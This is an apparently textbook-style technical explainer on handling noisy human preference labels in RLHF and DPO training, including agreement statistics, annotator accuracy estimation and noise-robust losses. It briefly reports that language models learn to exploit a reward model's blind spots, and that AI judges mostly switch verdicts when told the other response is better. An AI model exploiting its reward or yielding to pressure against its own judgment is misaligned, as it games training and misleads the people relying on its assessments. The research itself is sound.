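# When to collect another human judgment instead of reweighting noisy preference labels

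## What can be done with a doubtful preference label

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt one person judged better. The prompt and its two responses make up a comparison. Companies that build language models collect labels on many thousands of comparisons and train on them so that the models produce more of what people prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But some labels are wrong, and others record a taste that another person would not share. A team that doubts a label can change how it uses the label in training, or pay someone to judge the comparison again.

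HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains a comparison with the prompt "How do you study for a test efficiently?" The response labeled better is "That's a tough one." The other recommends splitting the material into smaller parts, reviewing it every day, avoiding distractions and resting well.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, found this comparison after training ten reward models, which learn from preference labels to score responses, on the same data in different orders. On average, the models scored "That's a tough one" 5.86 points below the full answer, even though they had been trained on this label. In about a quarter of the training comparisons, the average score was higher for the response the label had marked as worse.

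A team that finds such a label has six options:

| Option | Weight of the existing label | New human judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep it | 1 | none |
| Give it less weight | between 0 and 1 | none |
| Drop it | 0 | none |
| Flip it | −1 | none |
| Have another person judge the comparison (re-annotation) | depends on the new verdict | one, on the same comparison |
| Spend the money on a new comparison | unchanged | one, on a different comparison |

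Keeping, down-weighting, dropping and flipping are all settings of one number, and changing that number is what reweighting means. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this idea, in which each comparison has its own weight that can slide from full trust through irrelevance to full reversal. (Their scale runs from 1 to 0, with one half as the point where the label stops mattering.)

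Flipping the label is the most aggressive option. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the fifth of the data with the lowest score gaps, and it did worse than chance on held-out comparisons. After they flipped those labels, the data was about as useful as normal data. They also sorted held-out comparisons by score gap into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 judge them. In the lowest group, GPT-4 agreed with the original label 16.4% of the time, so if GPT-4 was right, flipping the whole group would have made about one in six labels wrong that had been right. In the group with gaps nearest zero, agreement was 54.4%, so a team would have almost no basis for choosing between keeping and flipping those labels.

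### How a label reaches the model

A reward model gives each response a score, r. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a labeler chooses A is 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the gap matters. In the study-tips comparison, the gap is −5.86, which gives 0.3%. If the ten models' scores are right, a labeler would choose "That's a tough one" about once in 350 tries.

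Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label pushes the scores with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model currently gives it. A label with a probability of 73% pushes with strength 0.27, and the study-tips label pushes with strength 0.997. This is sensible when the model is wrong and the label is right. However, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that mislabeled comparisons often end up among the ones the model "misranks". In those cases, the wrong labels push hardest. Long training makes this worse. In the 2024 experiments with HH-RLHF, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons peaked at around 4,500 training steps, then fell as the model fitted the errors.

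Classic RLHF then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Errors in the reward model carry over at this stage. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that these errors grow, because the language model learns to exploit the reward model's blind spots.

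Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, does without the separate reward model. It starts from a mathematical fact about the practice stage. A language model that has done as well as possible under the drift penalty gives each response its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a constant for the prompt, where β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives the score in terms of probabilities:

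r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt

Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the model in training, and π_ref(y) is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training raises the probability of the recorded labels by changing the language model itself.

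DPO also gives the most weight to examples where the model and the label disagree. This weighting seems necessary, because the language model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without it. A team that uses DPO has no reward model to inspect before the labels affect the language model.

### What noise does to the result

The noise rate, ε, is the probability that a label is the opposite of the correct one. The most quoted estimate for preference data is 20–40%, from Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). Wang and colleagues still cited that range in 2026.

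This number is imprecise. Gao and colleagues gathered it from earlier papers, counting as noise any disagreement with a reference such as an expert's verdict. Only one entry in their list concerns human labelers, crowd workers whose labels were noisy 19–37% of the time. The others concern AI judges and reward models. Estimates also vary with the dataset and the method. Pan and colleagues ran an automatic error-finding tool on five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the labels, depending on the dataset. For HH-RLHF it flagged 39%, while the ten reward models contradicted about 25%.

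The experiment in the 2024 paper has held up better than the estimate. To control the noise, Gao and colleagues needed correct labels to start from, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding a helpful dialogue. The researchers labeled the pairs by the reward model's scores, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's response beat that of the same model before preference training.

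Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above one half, but did harm at 50%. This pattern is plausible because each added 10 points of noise removes a larger share of the remaining surplus of correct labels over wrong ones. Among 100 labels, that surplus is 80 at 10% noise, 40 at 30%, 20 at 40%, and zero at 50%.

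The researchers corrupted the labels in three ways. They flipped some at random, made others wrong mostly where the two responses were close in quality, and derived others from an inaccurate reward model. At equal noise rates, the three kinds of error did similar damage. Dropping the comparisons with small score gaps helped against the second and third kinds, even when it discarded more than half of the data. It did not help against random flips, which affected clear comparisons as often as close ones.

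Newer models show the same decline. In 2026 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on HH-RLHF with DPO. Its win rate over the starting model fell from 85.4% with no added flips to 80.4% with 20% of labels flipped and 69.8% with 40%. These flips added to the errors already in the data. If a quarter of the labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 40% at random would leave 45% wrong. Luo and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing against a DPO model trained on the same data without added flips. On this test, where 50% is parity, ordinary DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30%.

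All of these experiments count a label as wrong when it differs from a reference label, an assumption that is often weak for real data.

### Three reasons to doubt a label

The first is a slip, where the labeler misread, got tired or clicked the wrong button, and would correct the label on a second look. "That's a tough one" is probably a slip. Slips seem to be common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though some of those changed answers will have come from people who were unsure both times. Almost any careful second person can correct a true slip.

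A question can also be hard to answer. Another HH-RLHF prompt asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The ten reward models scored them only 0.0027 apart, which makes the preference close to even. A wrong label here does little harm, and another vote would add little. Other hard questions have an answer that matters, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct, but the labeler can't tell what it is. In those cases, the value of a second opinion depends on who gives it. Xu and Jurgens mention a study in which untrained annotators could tell text by the language model GPT-3 from human writing only at chance level. More votes from such annotators would not have made the labels more reliable.

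Finally, careful people may disagree because they want different things. Such a comparison is contested, and neither verdict is an error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each comparison, and found that preferences diverged on 39% of comparisons in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these cases and identified one or more causes for each. Verbosity contributed to 38% and 44% of them, and outright errors in the responses to only 14% and 24%. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other 53, and which is better depends on the reader. Reward models trained in the standard way produced about as strong a preference for one response on contested comparisons as on those where people agreed.

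Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference at all, because the labeler had none and answered only to complete the task. Other labels seem to reflect different tastes but come from different readings of the instructions, as when one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. More labels under the same instructions would reproduce that confusion, so the remedy is to rewrite the instructions. How a team handles such labels can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their analysis, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

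A single label doesn't show why the labeler chose it, but further judgments can help identify the cause. If new labelers all disagree with the first label, it was probably a slip. If the new labelers disagree with each other, it helps to ask the same people again later. Answers that change suggest that the question is hard or that the labelers have no preference, while stable answers suggest that their preferences really differ or that they read the instructions differently.

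### Rearranging information or buying it

Reweighting uses only information the team already has, though that can be a lot. The ten reward models could flag the study-tips label as suspect because many other labels in the dataset favor answers that help the user. But the models learned from those labels, so agreement among all ten is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges. If most labelers share a mistake, the models will learn it, and reweighting will then give less weight to labels from the few people who got it right.

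Even the best algorithm cannot reliably detect a flipped label on a close comparison from that label alone. Luo and colleagues consider an ideal case in which a team knows the exact score gap of a comparison, has one label for it, and must decide whether someone flipped the label, with even odds beforehand. The best possible rule is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|gap|), which is 0.3% for a gap of 5.86, 27% for a gap of 1, and 50% for a gap of zero. On a close call, an honest labeler will often pick the lower-scoring response too, so a surprising label is weak evidence of a flip. Reweighting can therefore identify wrong labels on clear comparisons, but on close ones it can limit their combined damage but not identify them.

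Re-annotation adds evidence from outside the dataset. Suppose that a comparison has a correct answer, that nothing else is known about it, and that labelers are right 80% of the time, independently of each other. The first label then has an 80% chance of being correct, which rises to 94% if a second labeler agrees and drops to 50% if the second labeler disagrees. Labeling a new comparison also adds information, but about a different prompt. The doubtful label stays as it was, and the team relies on the larger dataset to outweigh it.

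An extra judgment is more worth paying for when the existing data leaves real doubt and a wrong label would teach the model something harmful. It would probably be wasted on the study-tips comparison, since the existing data already strongly favors one response. It would also be wasted on the two questions about running, because learning the wrong preference would do little harm.

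## Measuring how noisy the labels are

A team can't tell from its training results how often its labels are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained an 86-million-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF after flipping some of the labels at random. Flipping 10% of them lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. Estimates from other datasets vary too much to be a good guide, so the team should start with a small pilot on its own data.

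### Two judgments per comparison

For the pilot, the team draws a random sample of comparisons and has two people judge each one. If the comparisons already have labels, one new label for each is enough, provided that it comes from a different person who doesn't see the old label. Both people should work from the same instructions and see the two responses in random order. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) complain in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that researchers seldom check whether the items they used to measure agreement represent the whole dataset. A pilot that covered only doubtful-looking comparisons would probably make the labels seem worse than they are.

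The agreement rate, a, is the share of comparisons on which the two people choose the same response. Suppose that every comparison has a correct answer, that every labeler is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that labelers do better than chance, gives their accuracy:

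p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two people agree on 300 of 400 comparisons, a is 0.75 and p is about 0.85, so the noise rate ε is about 15%. This is lower than the 25% disagreement rate because only one of the two labels is wrong in each disagreement, so the 100 disagreements account for about 50 errors per labeler. The formula also implies that both people chose the worse response on about 9 other comparisons, so each labeler got about 59 of the 400 wrong.

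With 400 comparisons, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 71% to 79%, which puts ε between roughly 0.12 and 0.18. With only 100 comparisons, the range for ε would be 0.09 to 0.21. Collecting 400 new labels would cost only $200 at the 50 cents per label that Ghafouri and colleagues assume in a cost example.

Assuming that labelers are equally accurate introduces little error. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) defines a labeler's reliability as 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the labeler is right. Reliability is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The paper shows that the agreement rate between two people determines only the product of their reliabilities. Agreement of 75% could come from two people who are each right 85% of the time, or from one who is always right and one who is right 75% of the time.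 The average noise rate in the second case is 12.5%, close to the formula's 15%.

Differences in difficulty matter more. Suppose half of the comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses. Two people will agree on all the easy ones and half of the hard ones, so their agreement is again 75%. But a quarter of the labels are wrong, and the formula still gives 15%. Real datasets mix easy and hard comparisons, so the formula will usually underestimate the noise.

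Agreement on real preference data is often below 75%. *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, reports average human agreement of 67%, although its annotators had passed a test on ten easy comparisons and could mark ties. For HH-RLHF, Wu cites agreement of about 63% between the dataset's researchers and its annotators, and infers a noise rate of 10–15%, which seems too low because the formula gives 24.5%. Wu's 50 participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which would mean a noise rate of about a third.

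### The same agreement from different causes

The formula treats every disagreement as an error, even when people have different preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response, 30% prefer the other, and everyone reports their preference accurately. Two people chosen at random will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. They will also agree 58% of the time if one response is clearly better but each labeler picks the wrong one 30% of the time. Collecting more labels on the same comparison won't distinguish these cases, because a hundred people would split about 70 to 30 in both.

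A misleading comparison can produce the same split. One response might be confident and well written but contain a subtle mistake that 70% of people miss.

| Comparison | Two people agree | One person gives the same answer twice | Majority of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear answer, each person slips 30% of the time | 58% | 58% | right 78% of the time |
| Real preferences split 70:30 | 58% | nearly 100% | sides with the larger group 78% of the time |
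| Misleading, each person errs 70% of the time | 58% | nearly 100% if it misleads the same people each time | wrong 78% of the time |

More votes help correct slips. When people's preferences differ, more votes give a better estimate of how many people are on each side, but they don't make the smaller group wrong. On a misleading comparison, more votes make the majority label more likely to be wrong, and a majority of five would be wrong 84% of the time. The team has to find out which of these cases is common in its data to know how much another judgment would help.

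### Asking the same person again

Asking the same person twice helps to separate slips from firm preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

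Differences in taste between people can't explain this result, because each participant was judging for themselves. The agreement formula also applies to one person's repeated answers, if the errors on the two occasions are independent. Agreement of 68% then means each answer departs from the person's own usual preference about 20% of the time. The sample is small, so the true error rate could easily be from 12% to 31%. Participants could also call a tie, which makes the estimate rougher.

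Ghafouri and colleagues looked for ratings that didn't reflect a preference in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the person having no preference and 14 to the person forming one on the spot. Collecting another judgment doesn't help when labelers have no preference. The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, though, so they don't show how common either kind of answer is overall.

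Their finding that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flipped raises a different problem. The finding comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For each person, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. They then repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took the majority verdict. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

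The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, so a second judgment on harm depends on who gives it. But the consistent raters may not have been more accurate. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, and a careful rater who distinguishes between them may look inconsistent on this measure. Removing these raters could make the labels stricter without making them less noisy.

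Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5–8% of each person's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between and 15–20 repeats per person. This would expose many labelers who answer at random, but it can't rank the others, because with 20 repeats a consistency rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Reversing the order of the responses the second time also helps. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this when it asked people to rate how similar two responses were. It also included pairs of identical responses, and people gave these the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. In a preference pilot, someone who strongly prefers one of two identical responses probably isn't reading them.

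How the question is asked also affects the labels, and in one study changing it produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports repeated labels for 720 HH-RLHF comparisons from 33 computer science students, with two students assigned to each comparison. Each student chose the better response (or neither) and, at another time, rated each response separately from 1 to 5. The two students made the same choice 59% of the time, and a student's choice matched that same student's ratings 60% of the time.

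Only about a quarter of the comparisons that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other, and pooling all four labels left overall agreement unchanged. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual comparison. That may be too strong, because no student repeated the task in the same format. Some of the difference could be ordinary inconsistency of the kind that appeared in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

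One disagreement is weak evidence that a comparison is inherently ambiguous. A second judgment is easier to interpret if it uses the same format as the first. Otherwise, a team can't tell whether the second person disagreed or answered a different question.

### Asking for reasons

An annotator's written reason for a surprising label can show whether the label was a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The study counted a label as an error if no annotator who had given it still stood by their own reason.

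The annotators judged 88.6% of their own reasons valid, but 37.6% of the sentence pairs had at least one label that counted as an error. After the researchers removed the errors, the pairs still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average, so much of the disagreement was real. The error rate would probably be lower in a random sample, because the researchers drew the pairs from a collection known for disagreement. The annotators also read each other's reasons, which may have changed some minds.

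This method is slow. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, and their combined time came to roughly 20 minutes per sentence pair. The method makes sense for a sample of disagreements but hardly for a whole dataset.

People can also write convincing reasons for choices they didn't make. Wu showed this with an experiment on choice blindness, which means failing to notice that one's choice has been switched. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 HH-RLHF comparisons and explained half of their choices on a page that displayed only the selected response. Four times per person, the page displayed the rejected response instead. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a response that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the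 participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

In 34.5% of the swaps, the reasons fitted the response the person had originally chosen, and they clearly drew on the substitute in only 21%. Most of the rest were too vague to trace. Wu also never asked participants to choose again, so the experiment doesn't measure how stable their choices were. It therefore doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary.

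The result does make it a bad idea to show labelers a recorded verdict and ask them to confirm it, because many would approve the opposite of what they chose. A second judgment is more useful if the labeler compares both responses afresh, without seeing the earlier verdict. The same applies to AI judges. Wu simply told 15 language models that they had picked the response they had actually rejected, and nine of them almost never accepted this. But when Wu told models that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched to it about 91% of the time.

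### Mistakes that people share

Repeated questions and extra votes won't expose a mistake that most people make. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to mark names in text where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Such shared errors count as agreement, so they raise estimated accuracy when they should lower it.

AI judges also tend to make the same errors, which matters if a team wants to use one as a cheap second labeler. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test of nine AI judges on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Because of this overlap, the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Shared biases are a likely cause, and *JABER* (2026) lists response length and presentation order among the factors that consistently influence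 AI judges.

An expert with enough time to check the facts can find errors that labelers share, but only by reviewing comparisons on which the labelers agreed. In the 400-comparison pilot, the formula predicts that both labelers are wrong in about 3% of the comparisons they agree on. If an expert checks 100 of these and finds 10 clear errors, the labelers are probably making the same mistakes, and more votes from the same pool would not be worth buying.

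The expert should also look at some of the disagreements. If one response contains a factual error, the expert can settle the matter, and a more careful labeler might have done so too. If both responses are sound and differ only in length or tone, the comparison is probably contested, and the expert's preference then deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

### Estimating each labeler's accuracy

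The pilot gives an average noise rate, but some labelers may be much more accurate than others. Three people who have judged the same comparisons provide enough information to tell them apart, if their errors are independent. Suppose that Ana and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ana and Chloe 66%, and Ben and Chloe 62%. Computing 2a − 1 for each pair gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each of these numbers is the product of two people's reliabilities, so Bonald and Combes can isolate one person's:

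Ana's reliability² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

Ana's reliability is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Chloe. It needs at least three people, because two would give only one product for two unknowns.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for patient records, in which doctors may disagree and the true answer is unknown. A common version starts with the majority answer on each item. It then estimates each labeler's error rates against the current answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the accurate labelers, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. Because a labeler can have a different error rate for each correct answer, the method can reveal someone who tends to pick whichever response comes first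 when labeling preferences.

Knowing each labeler's accuracy can change the verdict on a comparison. If Ben and Chloe choose one response and Ana chooses the other, the majority has only a 51% chance of being right. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, the answer with two of the three votes has an 11% chance of being correct, partly because that answer was rare to begin with. In cases like Ana's, another judgment from an accurate labeler would be worth a lot, even though a two-to-one vote might have looked good enough.

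Dawid-Skene estimation needs labelers to judge some of the same items. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that no labeler has to judge every item, but each must share items with several others. It suggests assigning work so that every pair of labelers has some items in common. Halving the error in a pair's agreement rate takes about four times as many shared items.

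The 400-comparison pilot would have too little overlap for this. If 40 people share the work, there are 780 possible pairs of people, and the average pair has about half a comparison in common. Having all 40 judge the same 100 comparisons would give every pair 100 in common, but it would take 4,000 labels, which cost $2,000 at 50 cents each. The team also needs to record who gave each label. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain only the prompt, the responses and the label, which makes it impossible to estimate anyone's accuracy afterwards.

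This method also goes wrong when raters share mistakes, because it counts each agreeing vote as separate evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. In that example, a method that assumes the judges' mistakes are independent picks the wrong answer even when given each judge's correct accuracy.

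Dawid-Skene estimation also assumes that each comparison has one correct answer. If 70% of labelers prefer detailed responses and 30% prefer short ones, the method will tend to treat the majority's preference as correct and rate the other labelers as inaccurate. A team that then gives those labelers less weight would remove a real preference from its data. The accuracy estimates are more reliable when they come from comparisons that someone can check, such as those about a calculation or a factual question.

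## What reweighting can and cannot repair

A team that has estimated its noise rate can use it to correct for label errors during training. Other methods work without a noise rate, either by identifying labels that seem wrong or by using a small trusted dataset to set each label's weight. All of these methods depend on assumptions about where the errors are.

### Correcting for a known noise rate

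Let p be the probability that the model gives to a recorded label. The ordinary training loss for that label, L(chosen, rejected), is −log p. If the label were reversed, the loss would be L(rejected, chosen), or −log(1 − p). Label smoothing, the simplest correction, mixes the two:

(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) + ε L(rejected, chosen)

Label smoothing changes each label's push on the model from 1 − p to 1 − p − ε, where p is the probability the model gives that label. With ε at 0.1, a label stops pushing once p reaches 90%. This keeps the model from becoming very confident about any single label, which limits how thoroughly it can memorize the wrong ones.

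However, smoothing further shrinks the score gaps that noise has already shrunk, rather than restoring them. For example, if response A's true score is 1 higher than response B's, 73% of careful labelers would choose A. If random errors flip 20% of the labels, only 64% will favor A, which corresponds to a gap of 0.57. Smoothing with ε at 0.2 then lowers the learned probability to 58% and the gap to 0.34.

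Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss is unbiased, which means that its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. To see why, write L₊ for the ordinary loss on the correct label and L₋ for the loss on its reverse. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the formula gives [(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is flipped, and it gives [(1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊] / (1 − 2ε). The average is

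[((1 − ε)² − ε²) L₊ + (ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)) L₋] / (1 − 2ε) = L₊

The L₋ terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. In the example above, the learned probability goes back up to 73%.

Reweighting corrects the average loss but increases its variance. At ε = 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and its reverse gets −0.33. At ε = 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the correction adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the factor that scales each label's gradient. At ε = 0.4, that adds 2 to a factor that would otherwise lie between 0 and 1, whether the label is right or wrong. Because the factor never shrinks to zero, a model large enough to memorize individual labels can keep widening the score gap on the wrong ones.

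### How much information is left

Suppose that 60% of careful labelers would choose response A. Among 100 clean labels, A leads by 20 on average, with a scatter of about 10 in either direction. If random errors flip 40% of the labels, the average lead shrinks to 4, but the scatter is still about 10. The lead is now one-fifth as large relative to the scatter, and that ratio grows only with the square root of the number of labels, so the team would need 25 times as many labels to make the lead as clear as before.

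In general, the lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so a noisy label carries roughly (1 − 2ε)² of a clean label's information:

| Noise rate ε | Weight on the label | Weight on its reverse | Share of a clean label's information | Noisy labels worth 1,000 clean ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.64 | about 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.36 | about 2,800 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0.16 | about 6,300 |
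| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 0.04 | 25,000 |

This rule is accurate for close comparisons but overestimates the information in noisy labels for clear ones. Where 90% of careful labelers would agree, a label with a 20% chance of being flipped carries about 17% of a clean label's information about the score gap, compared with the rule's estimate of 36%.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound with the same factor. With n labels and d adjustable parameters, the error in the learned parameters is at most on the order of √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), so compensating for the noise takes 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The cleanest version of the proof covers a model in which only the last layer changes, and it assumes that the starting model produces varied enough responses. For a full neural network, the bound doesn't shrink to zero however many labels there are.

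If the flips are random and nothing else in the data shows which labels were flipped, the choice of loss can't change the figures in the table. The unbiased loss corrects the average, but 100,000 labels with 40% noise still hold only about as much information as 4,000 clean ones.

### Using the wrong noise rate

The proof assumes the team knows the noise rate ε. If the team uses ε′ instead, the result is on average the same as training with a noise rate of (ε − ε′) / (1 − 2ε′). For example, if the true rate is 20% and the team uses 10%, 12.5% noise remains. A comparison with a true gap of 1 would then get a gap of 0.72, which is still closer than the 0.57 it would get without any correction.

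Guessing too high is riskier. With a true rate of 20% and a guess of 30%, the same comparison gets a gap of 1.7. On comparisons where more than 83% of careful labelers would agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps widening the gap. An unsure team should therefore choose a value near the low end of its estimate.

When Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed noise rates from 0.1 to 0.4 on HH-RLHF, 0.1 worked best, even though the ten reward models described earlier contradicted about 25% of the dataset's labels. This is probably because errors cluster on close comparisons, so a correction based on the average noise rate is too strong for clear ones.

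### Errors that lean one way

The unbiased loss also assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) derives the bias in training when this isn't true. The bias is the average, over all comparisons, of the flip probability times the difference between the reversed label's push on the model and the correct label's push. Two datasets with the same noise rate can therefore bias training by very different amounts, depending on which comparisons are mislabeled.

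Suppose that labelers are biased toward longer responses. On half of the comparisons, the longer response is better and everyone chooses it. On the other half, the shorter one is better, but 60% of labelers still choose the longer one, so the overall noise rate is 30%. Ordinary training on the second half would teach the model to prefer the longer, worse response with probability 60%. Correcting for noise with ε = 0.3 raises this to 75%.

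The correction made things worse because it multiplies the labels' distance from an even split by 1 / (1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 here, whether or not the majority is right. It can restore a preference that random noise has weakened, but it can't reverse one that most labelers got wrong.

A habit of choosing whichever response comes first is much less harmful. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomly swapping the two positions turns this kind of error into ordinary random noise. Swapping wouldn't correct a preference for length or for a recognizable writing style, because both move with the response. It therefore wouldn't help with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers, an example from the paper.

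In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show that treating patterned errors as random can make a model less accurate. They flipped labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by an AI judge, according to features of the responses such as length. With 20% of labels flipped, the unbiased loss raised a small model's accuracy on clean comparisons from 58.6% to 61.7%. With 40% flipped, it lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 47.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

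### Estimating a flip probability for each comparison

Xu and colleagues propose FA-DPO, which gives each comparison its own ε. It treats labeling as two steps: a person forms a preference, and then something such as a distraction may flip the recorded label. If p is the probability of the label without flips, the probability of seeing it in the data is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Training raises this quantity instead of p. The label's push becomes the ordinary push, 1 − p, multiplied by

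(1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

The study-tips label has a p of about 0.3%, so an estimated ε of 0.2 cuts its push from 0.997 to 0.009. A label with a p of 73% and the same ε keeps about two thirds of its push. When ε reaches 0.5, a label has no push, and above that training pushes toward the opposite verdict.

A small logistic regression estimates each ε from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their DPO-implied scores. For each of these quantities, the regression uses the average of the two responses' values and the absolute difference between them. Training alternates between the regression and the language model.

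The guarantees for this method are partly circular. The paper proves that the language model learns the true preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the regression finds the correct flip probabilities if the language model already predicts the true preferences. Neither condition holds at the start, and with only one label per comparison, we can't tell whether labelers are making mistakes or the responses are nearly equal in quality.

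The features also don't include which response the labeler chose. The regression can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ greatly. It can't learn that labelers favor longer responses, so it couldn't represent the bias in the example above.

### Ignoring implausible labels

In ordinary DPO, a label's weight in the gradient approaches its maximum of 1 as the label becomes less plausible under the model. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) show that smoothing lowers this limit and the unbiased loss raises it, but neither brings it to zero. They argue for a "redescending" loss, a statistical term meaning that an outlier loses its influence as it becomes more extreme.

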